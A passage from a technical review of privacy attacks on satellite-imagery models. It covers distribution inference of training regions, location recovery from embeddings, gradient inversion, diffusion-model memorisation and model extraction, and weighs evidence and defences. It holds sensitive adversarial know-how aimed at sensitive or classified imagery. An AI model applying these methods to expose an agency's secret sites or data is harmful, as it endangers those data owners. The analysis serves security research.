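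On a collection of celebrity faces, this black-box attack was right 89.6 per cent of the time when distinguishing smile detectors trained on 50 per cent women from those trained on 20 per cent women. A white-box attack on the same task was right only 57.6 per cent of the time. Across a range of proportions, the black-box attack's accuracy averaged 85.3 per cent. This fell to 77.8 per cent when the target returned only labels, and to 71.0 per cent when the adversary built the shadow models on a ready-made face-recognition network that the owner had not used.

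Accuracy depends on how different the candidates are, so Suri and Evans convert it into the number of training records that would give an adversary equally good evidence:

n = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log(max(a/b, (1 − b)/(1 − a)))

Here ω is the attack's accuracy, and a and b are the smaller and larger proportions. For an attack that distinguishes 20 from 50 per cent women with 89.6 per cent accuracy, n is about 2.1. A leak that small is negligible for many properties, but it could be enough to identify the source of an archive whose tiles all come from one of two countries, since a single tile would reveal which.

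Overfitting affects distribution inference differently from membership inference. Suri and colleagues found that distribution inference usually worked after just one pass through the training data. On the face models, it became less effective once they began to overfit. The attack detects what a model has learned about its data as a whole, so the training methods that weaken LiRA may do little to hide which region the training imagery came from.

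### Why region shows in a model's errors

These experiments used faces, X-rays and tables of personal records. Satellite images of two cities can differ much more than two mixtures of faces, and models often perform badly outside the area where they were trained. In *SpaceNet MVOI* (2019), researchers trained one model to find buildings in Las Vegas and another to find them in a different area, and neither could find buildings in the other's area. In *Map Generation from Large Scale Incomplete and Inaccurate Data Labels* (2020), a model trained on Las Vegas had a recall of 82 per cent there and 25 per cent in Austin, Texas. The Austin labels came from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, so differences in labelling may explain part of the drop.

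The pattern also appears in work with radar. *SynSAR* (2026) compares models that estimate building heights in two Dutch cities. A model trained on Rotterdam had an average error of 6.66 metres there and 8.82 metres in Amsterdam, while one trained on Amsterdam had an average error of 5.38 metres there and 8.47 metres in Rotterdam. An adversary who guessed that each model was trained on the city where its error was smaller would be right about both models.

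However, a system does not always do better in the city it was trained on. *ResDepth* (2021) presents a method for correcting three-dimensional city models made from satellite images. Overall, the method did better in a city when it had trained on other districts of that city. But on Berlin's buildings, the version trained on Zurich had a smaller error than the version trained on Berlin, so the adversary's result can depend on which pixels they measure.

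### Three cities and three building classifiers

Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues gave an early demonstration of distribution inference on satellite imagery in *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery* (December 2023). They trained three classifiers to decide whether a tile contains a building, one each for Rio, Shanghai and Las Vegas. The tiles came from SpaceNet, a public collection of satellite images with building outlines. The Rio classifier was trained on 5,553 tiles, each 200 metres across, and correctly classified about 92 per cent of another 1,389. The other two reached about 90 per cent.

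The adversary measured a classifier's loss on test images from all three cities and picked the city with the lowest loss, which is equivalent to the loss test. The team reports that this was effective at identifying the training city. They assumed white-box access, but the method requires only the classifier's confidence in the correct label, so a paying customer could also use it if the interface returns scores.

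Three classifiers are a small sample, and even if the rule got all of them right, random guessing would do the same once in 27 attempts. A real adversary might have dozens of candidate countries, and the rule selects one of the candidates even when the right one is missing. One model in the *SynSAR* experiments was trained on simulated radar images and no data from either Dutch city. Its error was 7.73 metres in Rotterdam and 7.50 metres in Amsterdam, so the rule would have selected Amsterdam.

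The cities also differ in difficulty. *SpaceNet* (2018) reports that buildings were easiest to find in Las Vegas, out of four cities, partly because its houses are well separated and similar in size. A classifier might therefore have a low loss on Las Vegas wherever its training images came from. The threshold test is designed for this problem, but Lanier and colleagues did not use it.

The images also differed in resolution. The Rio images had pixels of 50 centimetres and the other two sets had pixels of 30 centimetres. A classifier trained on Rio could do worse on the other cities because their images are sharper, even if the buildings looked the same. An adversary who detected this difference would have a clue to the sensor, but not evidence of place. The experiment did not test sensor or season separately.

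Each classifier also had a different architecture: VGG-19 for Rio, ResNet-50 for Shanghai and ResNet-152 for Las Vegas. Since the adversary compares losses within one classifier, the architectures alone cannot explain a correct answer. But they make it impossible to tell how much the gaps in loss depend on the city and how much on the architecture. A clearer experiment would train several classifiers with the same architecture on each city.

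The adversary's biggest advantage was having images from the same collection as the training set. For Rio, the team chose the test tiles at random, so many probably came from the same scenes as the training tiles, with the same haze and sun angle. A real adversary would more likely have images from another satellite and another date, labelled under different rules. The classifier might do badly on all of these images, whichever city they showed.

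Suri and Evans found how much such details can matter when they repeated an earlier white-box attack on models trained on census records. The attack tried to tell whether a model's training set was 38 or 65 per cent women. It was right 97 per cent of the time in the original design, where the adversary's data overlapped with the owner's. Its accuracy fell to 62 per cent after they removed the overlap and matched the sets in size and labels, because the original attack had mostly detected differences other than the proportion of women.

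Lanier and colleagues show that the training region can meaningfully affect a satellite classifier's losses. It is still unknown how often an outsider could identify that region from a long list using independently collected images.

### Training on edge maps

As a defence, the same team proposed removing regional clues from the images before training. Roof colour and the amount of greenery differ greatly between Shanghai and Las Vegas, but they are little help in telling whether a tile contains a building. If the owner could transform the images so that all cities looked statistically alike, a classifier could not learn regional differences. The team approximated this with the Canny edge detector, which turns an image into a line drawing of its sharpest changes in brightness. They trained classifiers on these edge maps and then tested them on the original images.

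The defence prevented the inference in two of three cases. It also improved performance on test images in two of three cases, which is unusual for a privacy measure. But an adversary guessing at random among three cities would also be wrong two times out of three on average, and would get the same score if every classifier had its lowest loss on the same city. Three cases are too few to tell whether the defence hid the region or just disturbed the losses.

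The adversary in this experiment did not adapt to the defence. Someone who knew about it could convert the test images into edge maps to match the classifier's training data. Street grids and the spacing between houses remain visible in edge maps, and either might identify a city. The defence also suits only tasks that depend on shape, because edge maps discard much of the information useful for identifying crops or camouflage paint.

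The model's owner can also change the mix of training images. Suri and colleagues removed records until the training set looked balanced, which cut the accuracy of their attack on the face models from 85.3 to below 54 per cent. This requires the owner to know which property to hide. An agency could balance its tiles by region, but only if it had suitable images from elsewhere.

Differential privacy is poorly suited to this problem because it limits the influence of any single record, and a region is a property that thousands of records share. The NIST taxonomy cites several studies in which differential privacy failed to stop property inference. In Suri and colleagues' test on census data, it lowered the attack's average accuracy from 82.5 to 69.3 per cent, but accuracy rose to 86.4 per cent when the adversary trained the shadow models with the same privacy method.

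Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, takes a different approach, which is to make a model's error rates equal across groups. The owner trains on one candidate distribution and then continues training on the other, with a penalty for unequal errors. The paper derives the bound

advantage ≤ Δ × W

where Δ is the larger of the gaps between the groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. W measures how much the mix of groups differs between the two candidates, and is at most 1. Suppose a building classifier recognises 92 per cent of building tiles in one region and 80 per cent in another, with equal false positive rates. The advantage is then at most 0.12, so an adversary choosing between the two regions would be right at most 56 per cent of the time.

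The proof covers only how often the model answers "yes" under each candidate, so it may not apply to an attack that compares full sets of confidence scores, as the KL method does. Naidu tested the defence on tables, text and face images. On US income data, it cut the accuracy gap that the adversary exploits from about 15 to under 4 per cent. Nobody has reported a test on satellite images.

### From regions to single sites

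*Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes narrower versions of the attack, called property existence attacks, in which the adversary wants to know whether a property appears in the training data at all. One candidate share is then zero and the other is above zero. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of whether a training set contained any images of one brand of car. For a satellite model, the equivalent might be one class of submarine.

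An adversary could also target a single site. *SoK* defines subject-level distribution inference, which resembles user-level membership inference but does not require the adversary to hold any of the exact records. A naval base that supplied 20 of 100,000 tiles would probably affect a model's overall behaviour much less than a whole country does, so the experiments on satellite cities provide little evidence about single sites.

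Large models trained on unlabelled imagery present a separate difficulty. Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (*Pretrain Where?*, 2026) trained seven versions of SatMAE, a widely used model for satellite imagery, on 700,000 images each. Each of six versions used images from a different continent, and the seventh used an equal mix from all six. The team then froze each version and trained a small model on top of it for tasks such as classifying land cover and estimating population.

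The version trained only on Europe did best on both global tests and tests limited to single continents. On a global test of scene classification, it scored 33 per cent accuracy, against 23 per cent for the equal mix and 15 per cent for the Africa-only version. *How Does the Spatial Distribution of Pre-training Data Affect Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2025) found instead that balanced mixes often beat regional ones. Neither study ran an attack, but Kaur and colleagues' result suggests that the loss test could mislead, because good performance in Africa would be poor evidence that a model's original training images came from there.

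Recent work also extends property inference to diffusion models, which underlie many image generators. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, cites experiments in which every type of diffusion model tested leaked properties of its training set. An attacker can examine the images a generator produces, whereas most satellite monitoring models return only labels, bounding boxes or scores.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk, because it reveals a general fact about a dataset and nothing about a particular person. That is reasonable for most medical or commercial data, but a monitoring agency may need to keep the general fact secret. The paper allows for greater risk in federated learning, where a property of one participant's data may describe just one or a few people. By the same logic, a property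 of one agency's tiles could describe one country's targets.

### Location in embeddings

There is more direct evidence from satellite data on the other question, which place an embedding describes. In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the coordinates of 284 European solar farms from embeddings of the sites. They chose solar farms because the panels look much alike everywhere. If the sites had been on different kinds of land, a predictor could have used the difference between, say, olive groves and peat bogs.

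The team tested AlphaEarth, Google's embedding dataset, and two versions of Tessera, a similar model. Both products summarise a year of satellite observations for every 10-metre pixel, and neither takes coordinates as an input. For each farm, the team took the median of each number in the embedding across the farm's pixels. They trained predictors ranging from linear regression to neural networks with eight hidden layers, and tested them on farms left out of training. Farms within 25 kilometres of each other were kept in the same group, so that a predictor could not succeed by matching a farm to a close neighbour in the training data.

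For comparison, they also predicted coordinates from raw measurements by Sentinel-2, a European satellite system that records 13 wavelength bands. One version used the pixel at the centre of the farm, and another used a block of nine pixels.

| Input | Numbers per farm | Mean error | Median error | Mean error with countries weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 64 | 180 km | 145 km | 333 km |
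| Tessera v1.1 | 128 | 236 km | 175 km | 614 km |
| Tessera v1 | 128 | 257 km | 178 km | 676 km |
| Sentinel-2, nine pixels | 117 | 381 km | 290 km | 807 km |
| Sentinel-2, centre pixel | 13 | 392 km | 305 km | 815 km |
| Random guess | – | 1,350 km | – | – |

Comparing the embeddings with a random guess makes them look better than they are. The guess can be any latitude and longitude within the range of the training farms, including a point in the sea or in a country with no farms in the sample. But 231 of the 284 farms are in Spain. Someone who always answered "Madrid" would be within about 600 kilometres of any farm on the Spanish mainland without looking at an embedding.

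The Sentinel-2 predictors are a fairer comparison because they were trained on the same farms and could also benefit from most of them being in Spain. AlphaEarth's mean error is less than half of theirs, so its embeddings contain more usable information about location than the raw pixel values do. However, the embeddings draw on a whole year of data, including radar, while the Sentinel-2 inputs have only one value per band for each pixel and don't show how the place changed over the year. An adversary with a year of raw images might match the embeddings.

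The concentration in Spain also lowers AlphaEarth's mean error, which rises from 180 to 333 kilometres (95 per cent confidence interval 201 to 486) when every country counts equally. Portugal and Romania have only two farms each, so these figures are rough.

A harder test left out one country at a time. AlphaEarth's errors were 157 to 189 kilometres for the United Kingdom, depending on the predictor, and 884 to 1,515 kilometres for Romania. They were 232 to 633 kilometres for Spain, but leaving out Spain meant the predictors had only 53 farms to learn from. An adversary trying to locate sites in a closed country may have the same difficulty, unless the same model's embeddings are available for known places there. Zhang and colleagues caution that their predictors may partly rely on patterns specific to a country or to the dataset.

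The design of these models helps explain why location can be recovered from their embeddings. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that AlphaEarth learned by reconstructing climate and elevation data as well as images, and climate and elevation both vary by region. Tessera processes each pixel without its neighbours, so any geographic pattern in its output has to come from the imagery. The team found that only about 9 per cent of the variation in the raw embedding numbers occurs over distances below 640 metres. Much of what an embedding describes is therefore regional, which makes it more useful to an adversary who wants to identify the country than to one who wants an exact position.

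### What an adversary would learn about an undisclosed site

Suppose an intelligence agency watches an undisclosed missile base and uses pictures of it to train a detector. If an adversary discovers that the training images came from a certain region, this suggests that the agency has labelled images from there and considers the region worth covering, but the base could still be any of hundreds of places. The discovery may not surprise a country that already expects surveillance, although an unexpected region or season could reveal a new interest of the agency's.

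An embedding of the base is more specific, because it describes one place. If it leaked from an analyst's saved search, it would suggest that someone was interested in that place, though it would not show whether the base was in anyone's training set. With an error of 180 kilometres, the adversary would have to search a circle of about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. That might be precise enough to tell which of several known facilities the analyst was studying, but the area is far too large to identify the base from the embedding alone.

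A public map of embeddings could make the search much more precise. *Earth Embeddings* (Stewart, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes similarity search, in which a user looks for places with embeddings like a given one, as a standard use of these products. If the leaked embedding was copied unaltered from a public dataset, the adversary could search for an exact match and find the 10-metre pixel it belongs to, without predicting coordinates or recovering the original pixels. A private model has no such map, so the adversary would need the model's embeddings for known places to train a predictor, as Zhang and colleagues did.

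If a model was trained on embeddings, estimating locations from those embeddings can also reveal where its training data came from. An agency might train a small detector on the embeddings of 500 sites, and anyone who obtained the file of embeddings could estimate each site's location. Partners in federated learning who share only average embeddings would reveal less. An average over airfields in ten countries would probably obscure their locations, but an average over one country's airfields might still reveal the country. Zhang and colleagues did not test averages across sites.

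## Reconstructing images from models, updates and embeddings

Reconstruction attacks try to recover all or part of the owner's image, which an adversary cannot learn just by knowing which place an embedding describes. The adversary can start from a trained classifier, the updates that partners share in federated learning, an image generator or embeddings. Only attacks on generators and embeddings appear to have been tested on satellite data. The evidence for attacks on classifiers and shared updates comes from faces, digits and everyday photographs.

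### How to tell a copy from a likeness

A blurred picture of an airfield could be a poor copy of a training tile, or it could show what airfields generally look like. Wen, Liu and colleagues address this problem in a benchmark of ten attacks, another paper with the title *SoK*. They match each reconstructed image to the nearest training image and report two numbers:

distance = average difference between a reconstruction and its nearest training image

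coverage = different training images matched / size of the training set

If an attack on 1,000 tiles returns 1,000 perfect copies of one tile, the distance is 0 but the coverage is only 0.1 per cent.

Researchers often express the difference between two images as PSNR, in decibels. With pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(mean squared error)

so a higher value means a closer match. At 30 decibels the typical pixel is wrong by about 3 per cent of the brightness range, at 20 by 10 per cent, and at 10 by 32 per cent. Another measure, SSIM, compares local patterns of light and dark, and equals 1 for identical images.

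In principle, an adversary could reconstruct a training set by guessing images and testing each one for membership. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) proves that this works if the adversary can design the training data's distribution and the test is accurate enough. For n training images and a small failure probability δ, the paper's basic algorithm tests n²/δ candidates and needs a false positive rate of the order of δ²/n². With 1,000 images and δ at 0.01, that means 100 million candidates and a false positive rate of roughly one in ten billion. The LiRA results on overhead imagery were for a rate of one in a thousand. A real adversary also cannot choose the owner's data, and testing candidates from commercial archives could only confirm that images the adversary already has were in the training set.

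### Inverting a classifier

In model inversion, the adversary usually has white-box access to a classifier and picks one of its labels, such as "airport". They start with a random picture and change its pixels, leaving the parameters alone, until the classifier is confident that it shows an airport:

x̂ = argmin L(f(x), y) + λR(x), over all images x

Here L is the loss, f is the classifier, y is the label, R is a penalty on unnatural-looking images, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is an image prior, or an assumption about what real images look like. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) explains that the search needs a prior because a huge number of different inputs produce the same answer. Wen and colleagues show images from an early attack that look like random noise, although a separate classifier assigned them to the intended category with over 90 per cent confidence.

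A simple prior penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. A stronger one is a generator trained on similar public images, which limits the search to images it can produce. With black-box access, the adversary can instead run their own images through the classifier, record the confidence scores, and train a decoder to turn scores back into images. Each reconstruction then takes a single pass through the decoder.

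None of the ten attacks in the benchmark recovered a training set exactly. When Wen and colleagues increased the number of celebrity faces in the training set from 1,000 to 20,000, the black-box decoder's mean squared error fell from 0.081 to 0.039, but its coverage also fell, from 100 to 8 per cent. A generic picture is more likely to resemble some face in a larger training set, so part of the fall in error probably doesn't come from recovering individual images. Wen and colleagues conclude that the attacks mostly capture general information about the training set.

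A typical picture for a label can be damaging in face recognition, where each label is one person and the picture shows who it is. The label "airport" covers many airports, and what a typical airport looks like is not secret. A satellite classifier would be more at risk if it had a label for a single site or a single type of missile launcher, because the typical picture might show the object's shape as the owner's sensor records it. There appears to be no published test of model inversion on satellite imagery.

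### Inverting shared updates

An update in federated learning contains more information about individual images than a finished model does. In the simplest version, a participant runs the shared model on a few images, computes the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change with each parameter, and sends it to the server. The server knows the parameters, so it can search for images that would have produced that gradient.

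An attacker can calculate the exact input to some layers from their gradients. Suppose a network's first layer multiplies two pixel values, 0.2 and 0.8, by one weight each, then adds the results and a constant called the bias. If the loss changes by 0.5 for each unit of the layer's output, the gradient is 0.1 for the first weight, 0.4 for the second and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing each weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives the pixel values, 0.2 and 0.8. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proves that this method works for any network made only of fully connected layers like this one, as long as the gradients are not zero.

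Image classifiers rarely start with fully connected layers, so the server has to search. The usual method at the time looked for an image whose gradient had the smallest straight-line distance from the one received. Geiping and colleagues compared directions instead, because a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the model is already trained. Their objective is

x̂ = argmin 1 − ⟨g(x), g*⟩ / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g*‖) + α TV(x)

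where g* is the gradient received, g(x) is the gradient that a candidate image x would produce, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. TV(x) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the last term favours smooth images, and α sets its weight. The server starts with a random image, computes its gradient, changes the pixels to reduce the angle, and repeats. It can usually work out the labels beforehand from the gradient of the final layer.

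The older method averaged 6.9 decibels and the new one 14.0 on 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 photographs with a trained network. Geiping and colleagues also recovered recognisable pictures from ResNet-152, a large classifier of everyday photographs, although results varied greatly between images. The attack revealed much of a photograph of two fish but almost nothing of one of a black swan. Objects were often out of place in the recovered pictures, and a snake and a gecko each appeared more than once in theirs. The team attributes the lost positions to training on randomly altered images. Google's building detector was trained in a similar way, so an attack on such a model might show that a tile contains hangars without reliably showing where they are or how many there are.

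### Why batches, resolution and priors matter

Participants normally average the gradients of a batch of B images before sending them:

g* = (1/B) Σ ∇L(xⱼ, yⱼ), summed over the batch

The server still receives one number for each parameter, but it now has to recover B images. The number of pixel values in each image also grows with the square of its width. The ResNet18 classifiers that Duong and colleagues trained have about 11 million parameters. A three-colour UC-Merced image has 196,608 pixel values, so the unknowns outnumber the parameters once a batch has more than about 55 images. For AID's 600-by-600-pixel images, the limit is about 10. Additional wavelength bands would lower the limit further. Recovery can fail even below the limit, because the relation between pixels and gradients is complicated and very different images can have almost the same gradient.

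*Inverting Gradients* reported recognisable reconstructions of several images from a batch of 100, but *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) notes that these were low-resolution images, and that the method could handle only one high-resolution image at a time. Later methods raised these limits by using better priors. According to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), one increased the batch size to 48 by penalising candidates that differed from the consensus among several attempts, and another used a generator trained on public images.

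A generator G turns a short list of numbers z into an image, and the server searches over z for an image G(z) whose gradient matches the one it received. This reduces the number of unknowns and rules out images that look like noise. The generator works best when its training images resemble the secret ones. An adversary could train one on commercial satellite images, but it would then tend to fill gaps with whatever is common in those images. A convincing aircraft on the apron might therefore come from the generator rather than the secret tile.

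### Attacks on low-rank updates

Many developers now adapt a large pretrained model without retraining all of it. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze each large table of parameters and train two thin tables whose product is added to it. For a 384-by-384 table, a rank of 16 reduces the numbers to train and share from 147,456 to 12,288. This gives an attacker fewer numbers from which to reconstruct training images.

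*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this protects participants who adapt a vision transformer, a type of model that cuts each image into patches. A separate set of parameters, called positional embeddings, encodes where each patch belongs. LoRA normally freezes these too, so the update contains little information about position, and the attacks often produced images with the patches in the wrong order.

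The team let the server add trainable positional embeddings to every layer of the model before training began. Participants then also send gradients for these embeddings, which helps the server place the patches correctly. The table compares GIAS, an existing attack that uses a learned prior, with and without this change.

| Photographs | Images behind the update | GIAS | GIAS with added positions |
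|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | 1 | 15.8 dB | 25.9 dB |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | 4 | 12.1 dB | 21.0 dB |
| Cars, 64 × 64 pixels | 1 | 9.0 dB | 20.8 dB |
| Faces, 128 × 128 pixels | 1 | 11.7 dB | 19.5 dB |
| CIFAR-10, several training steps | 16 | 10.8–11.0 dB | 13.1–13.6 dB |

For a single CIFAR-10 image, the change cut the typical pixel error from about 16 to 5 per cent and raised SSIM from 0.34 to 0.79. Results for single images varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.3 decibels. At a rank of 16, the lowest tested, the change still added 10.7 decibels, so LoRA alone is weak protection if the server designs the model.

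The last row of the table is closest to normal federated learning, in which participants train for several steps on their own images before sending anything. The attack was much less effective there, with a typical pixel error of over 20 per cent and an SSIM below 0.24. The participants in Duong and colleagues' experiments each had dozens of images or more, at 256 or 600 pixels across, which would make reconstruction harder still.

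The attack also depends on who controls the model. Geiping and colleagues assumed that the server could not change the model's design to suit the attack. Badiya and colleagues argue that participants would probably accept the added embeddings, since they are openly part of the model and improve its performance. Allied agencies with their own engineers might ask why the embeddings were there, though they would not look like sabotage.

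Neither team used satellite imagery, and there appears to be no published test of gradient inversion on it. Everyday photographs usually have one main subject, and a reconstructed picture of a car is still useful if the car is in the wrong place. Much of a satellite tile's value is in the arrangement of its buildings and roads, so errors of position would do more harm to a reconstruction.

### Images memorised by generators

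An image generator can sometimes return a training image without any search. Most recent generators are diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise ε to an image x, and the model f learns to predict that noise by minimising

‖ε − f(√a x + √(1 − a) ε, t)‖²

where t is the step and a sets how much of the image remains at that step. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. If it has memorised an image, different random starts lead to nearly the same picture.

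Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, turned this into a black-box attack on Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on 160 million captioned images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures for each, 175 million in total. They flagged a picture as memorised if at least 10 of the 500 were almost identical to each other. To avoid matching pictures that only shared a plain background, they divided each picture into 16 squares and measured the difference between two pictures by the pair of corresponding squares that differed most.

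The attack found 94 training images by a strict measure of distance, and a manual check of the top 1,000 candidates added 13 more. Most had appeared at least 100 times in the training set, although the team had deliberately looked for duplicates. Imagen, a larger Google model, also reproduced 3 of its 500 most unusual training images, none of which had a duplicate. The same approach recovered none of the 10,000 most unusual images from Stable Diffusion.

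The attacker in these experiments knew the captions. For a generator of satellite images, the equivalent could be coordinates, which are much easier to guess than captions. An adversary could prompt the generator with the coordinates of a known airbase.

### What makes a satellite generator likely to copy

Copying depends heavily on repetition. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) compares two generators trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, one with some images repeated and one without. Images that appeared at least eight times were memorised, while those that appeared once behaved like images the model had never trained on. Satellite archives contain few exact duplicates but many pictures of the same places. If near-duplicates have a similar effect, a generator could memorise the fixed parts of an airfield, such as its runways, while the parked aircraft vary.

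Memorisation also depends on the size of the training set. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports that diffusion models start to copy their training images after a training time roughly proportional to the number of images. A duration that is safe for ten million images might therefore be far too long for ten thousand. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024), a generator of medical X-rays had memorised 32.6 per cent of its training images, and 54.5 per cent of its output was copies. A generator trained on a small classified archive would be closer to this case than to Stable Diffusion.

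Rare sites may be at greater risk, since *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds more copying where training images have few close neighbours. Detailed labels can also encourage copying. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that giving CIFAR-10 images random labels raised the share of copies in the output from zero to over 65 per cent. Precise coordinates might have the same effect, because they can tie each training image to a label that few others share. The comparison is imperfect because coordinates, unlike random labels, carry real information about the landscape.

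### A test on a satellite generator

Do and Kim (2026) report the most direct test so far in *GeoCore-9B*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model on about 10.5 million public images to generate satellite images from a text description, a resolution and a pair of coordinates. They then generated 500 images from coordinates alone and searched the whole training set for near-duplicates.

The comparison used embeddings from DINOv3-Sat, a separate satellite model. Real images in the collection had a median similarity of 0.882 to their nearest neighbour, and anything above 0.948 counted as a near-duplicate. The 500 generated images had a median of 0.791 and a maximum of 0.928, so none were near-duplicates.

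This is reassuring about large-scale copying but is weak evidence about rare copying. If one output in 200 were a copy, a sample of 500 would contain none about 8 per cent of the time. Carlini and colleagues chose captions that favoured copying, yet the copies they identified in Stable Diffusion made up at most one in about 3,300 of the pictures they generated. At that rate, a sample of 500 would probably contain no copies.

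Comparing embeddings of whole images can also miss a copy of part of an image. *TACO* (2026) distinguishes global memorisation, in which a generator reproduces an entire image, from local memorisation, in which it reproduces only part of one. Reproducing a secret compound in an otherwise invented landscape would be local memorisation. Do and Kim caution that their test cannot exclude localised or transformed copies.

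They also did not test an adversary who already has part of the image. *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie* (2024) describes a stronger check, which asks a diffusion model to restore a very badly damaged picture. The restoration is often almost perfect if the original was in the training set. Do and Kim adapted GeoCore-9B to remove clouds, so an adversary could try something similar with a cloudy commercial picture of a base. An unusually accurate restoration would suggest that the model had memorised the site, but the adversary would have to check its accuracy against the ground or another image.

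Even a perfect copy would lose some detail, because GeoCore-9B works on a compressed version of each image, with 32,768 numbers in place of 196,608. A decoder then turns the result back into pixels. Compressing and restoring real images gave an average of 31.5 decibels. Do and Kim warn that small, isolated objects may be lost, which could include the vehicles an adversary most wants to see.

### Decoding embeddings

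To reconstruct images from embeddings, an adversary needs pairs of images and the embeddings the model produces for them. They train a decoder on these pairs, then apply it to an embedding whose image they don't have. With access to the embedding model, they can make as many pairs as they like. How much of the image the decoder recovers depends mainly on what the model learned to preserve.

Prithvi-EO-2.0, an open satellite model, was trained to fill in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones, a method called masked reconstruction. Discarding the position of a road or the edge of a field would make this task harder, so the training favours embeddings that keep such details. It also produces a decoder.

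In *LEPA*, Scheurer, Sedona and colleagues (2026) rotated an image's grid of patch embeddings by 90 degrees and decoded it. Each patch appeared in its new position, but its contents kept their original orientation, so roads no longer met at the patch edges. The embedding must therefore have stored the arrangement of pixels inside the patch. When the team averaged neighbouring embeddings to make a smaller grid, the decoder no longer produced a realistic image.

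The team was studying how to rotate and resize embeddings, not how to attack them, and showed pictures without measuring how closely they matched the originals. They also had the model that produced the embeddings and a decoder tuned for the purpose. Still, an owner who shares patch embeddings from a model like Prithvi should assume that a partner with the same model can recover much of the image. Sharing an average over many patches is safer.

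AlphaEarth's annual embeddings store only 64 one-byte numbers per pixel. Benson and colleagues describe how, in training, decoders had to recover from these numbers how optical, radar and temperature measurements changed over the year. But each pixel's 64 numbers cover the whole year's images, so details that appear on only one date, such as an aircraft parked for an afternoon, are likely to be lost.

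*Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026) describes a way to measure what information about satellite measurements remains in embeddings, using farmland in Morocco. The researchers trained simple decoders to predict 272 summaries of the measurements from the embeddings, such as the average radar signal and the date of its peak. If a decoder makes accurate predictions for samples left out of its training, the information is still in the embedding, even if no single number in the embedding contains it. The summaries describe individual fields, and an adversary would need further work to turn them into a picture.

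The embeddings record lasting changes. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, rewrote the embeddings of AlphaEarth and Tessera as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. Some features responded to burned land, others to corn, solar farms or mines. Across fires, felled forests, landslides and new reservoirs, the features identified the expected year or pair of years for 85 per cent of the events that had not been used to select them. They could not narrow the date further. Among 17,014 forest clearings with known dates, the time of year made no difference to which annual embedding showed the clearing.

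Embeddings made from coordinates are much easier to reverse, because there is no image to recover. In *X Marks the Spot* (2026), a decoder for one such model, GeoCLIP, placed 67.9 per cent of locations to within a kilometre. Adjusting the predicted coordinates once, to bring their embedding closer to the one being reversed, raised this to 99.1 per cent. This works only on models that take coordinates as input, which AlphaEarth and Tessera do not.

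### What a poor reconstruction can still reveal

The layout of a site may remain recognisable even after much of the image's detail is lost. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) reduces AlphaEarth's 64 numbers to three to display them as colours, and field boundaries remain clearly visible. Runways and large security perimeters might also show up. But at 10 metres per pixel, a 40-metre aircraft is only four pixels long, and an annual summary would probably blur it into the tarmac unless it stayed in place all year.

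A reconstruction may also show what the sensor can resolve. Do and Kim trained a simple classifier to sort DINOv3-Sat embeddings into nine ranges of resolution. In tests on real images, it was right 76.9 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for always choosing the most common range. If a reconstruction from a shared update contained markings a few centimetres wide, and a second image confirmed them, the adversary would have a good idea of the sensor's resolution.

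Sharpness alone is poor evidence of the original image's resolution, because a generator can add false detail. GeoCore-9B can generate images of the same place at 1 metre or 32 metres per pixel, whatever the resolution of its training images for that place. A learned prior in gradient inversion could also add false detail. Blur is equally hard to interpret, since it may come from the attack rather than the satellite.

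The season is easier to see in broad areas of colour than in fine detail, so snow cover or green fields could remain recognisable in a reconstruction too poor to show a vehicle. This would help an adversary date an image recovered from a single update or from the embedding of a single scene. An annual embedding is much less useful for dating, because it combines data from the whole year in one set of numbers.

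## Copying a model by querying it

In model extraction, an adversary has the target model label a set of images and trains a surrogate on the results. This requires neither the target's parameters nor its training images. For example, an adversary might submit 10,000 overhead images to a company's online scene classifier and record each answer. They then train their own network as usual, with the classifier's answers in place of human labels. Finally, they run both models on held-out images and count how often the answers match.

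Attackers often query in rounds. After each round of training, they find the images for which the surrogate's predictions are least certain and submit those next, a technique called active learning.

Paid prediction services have faced model-copying attacks for a decade. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrated them on BigML, a commercial machine-learning platform, and *From Models to Services* (2026) cites later work that imitated production translation systems.

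### What each answer teaches the surrogate

When the target returns full scores, the surrogate's training loss for one image is

loss = −Σ p_k log q_k

where p_k is the target's score for label k and q_k is the surrogate's. When the target returns only a label y, the loss is

loss = −log q_y

Suppose the target gives a tile scores of 0.70 for airport, 0.25 for port and 0.05 for farmland. A surrogate trained on these scores minimises its loss by returning the same three numbers. If it is trained only on the label, it minimises its loss by putting all its confidence on "airport", so it does not learn that this airport looks a little like a port.

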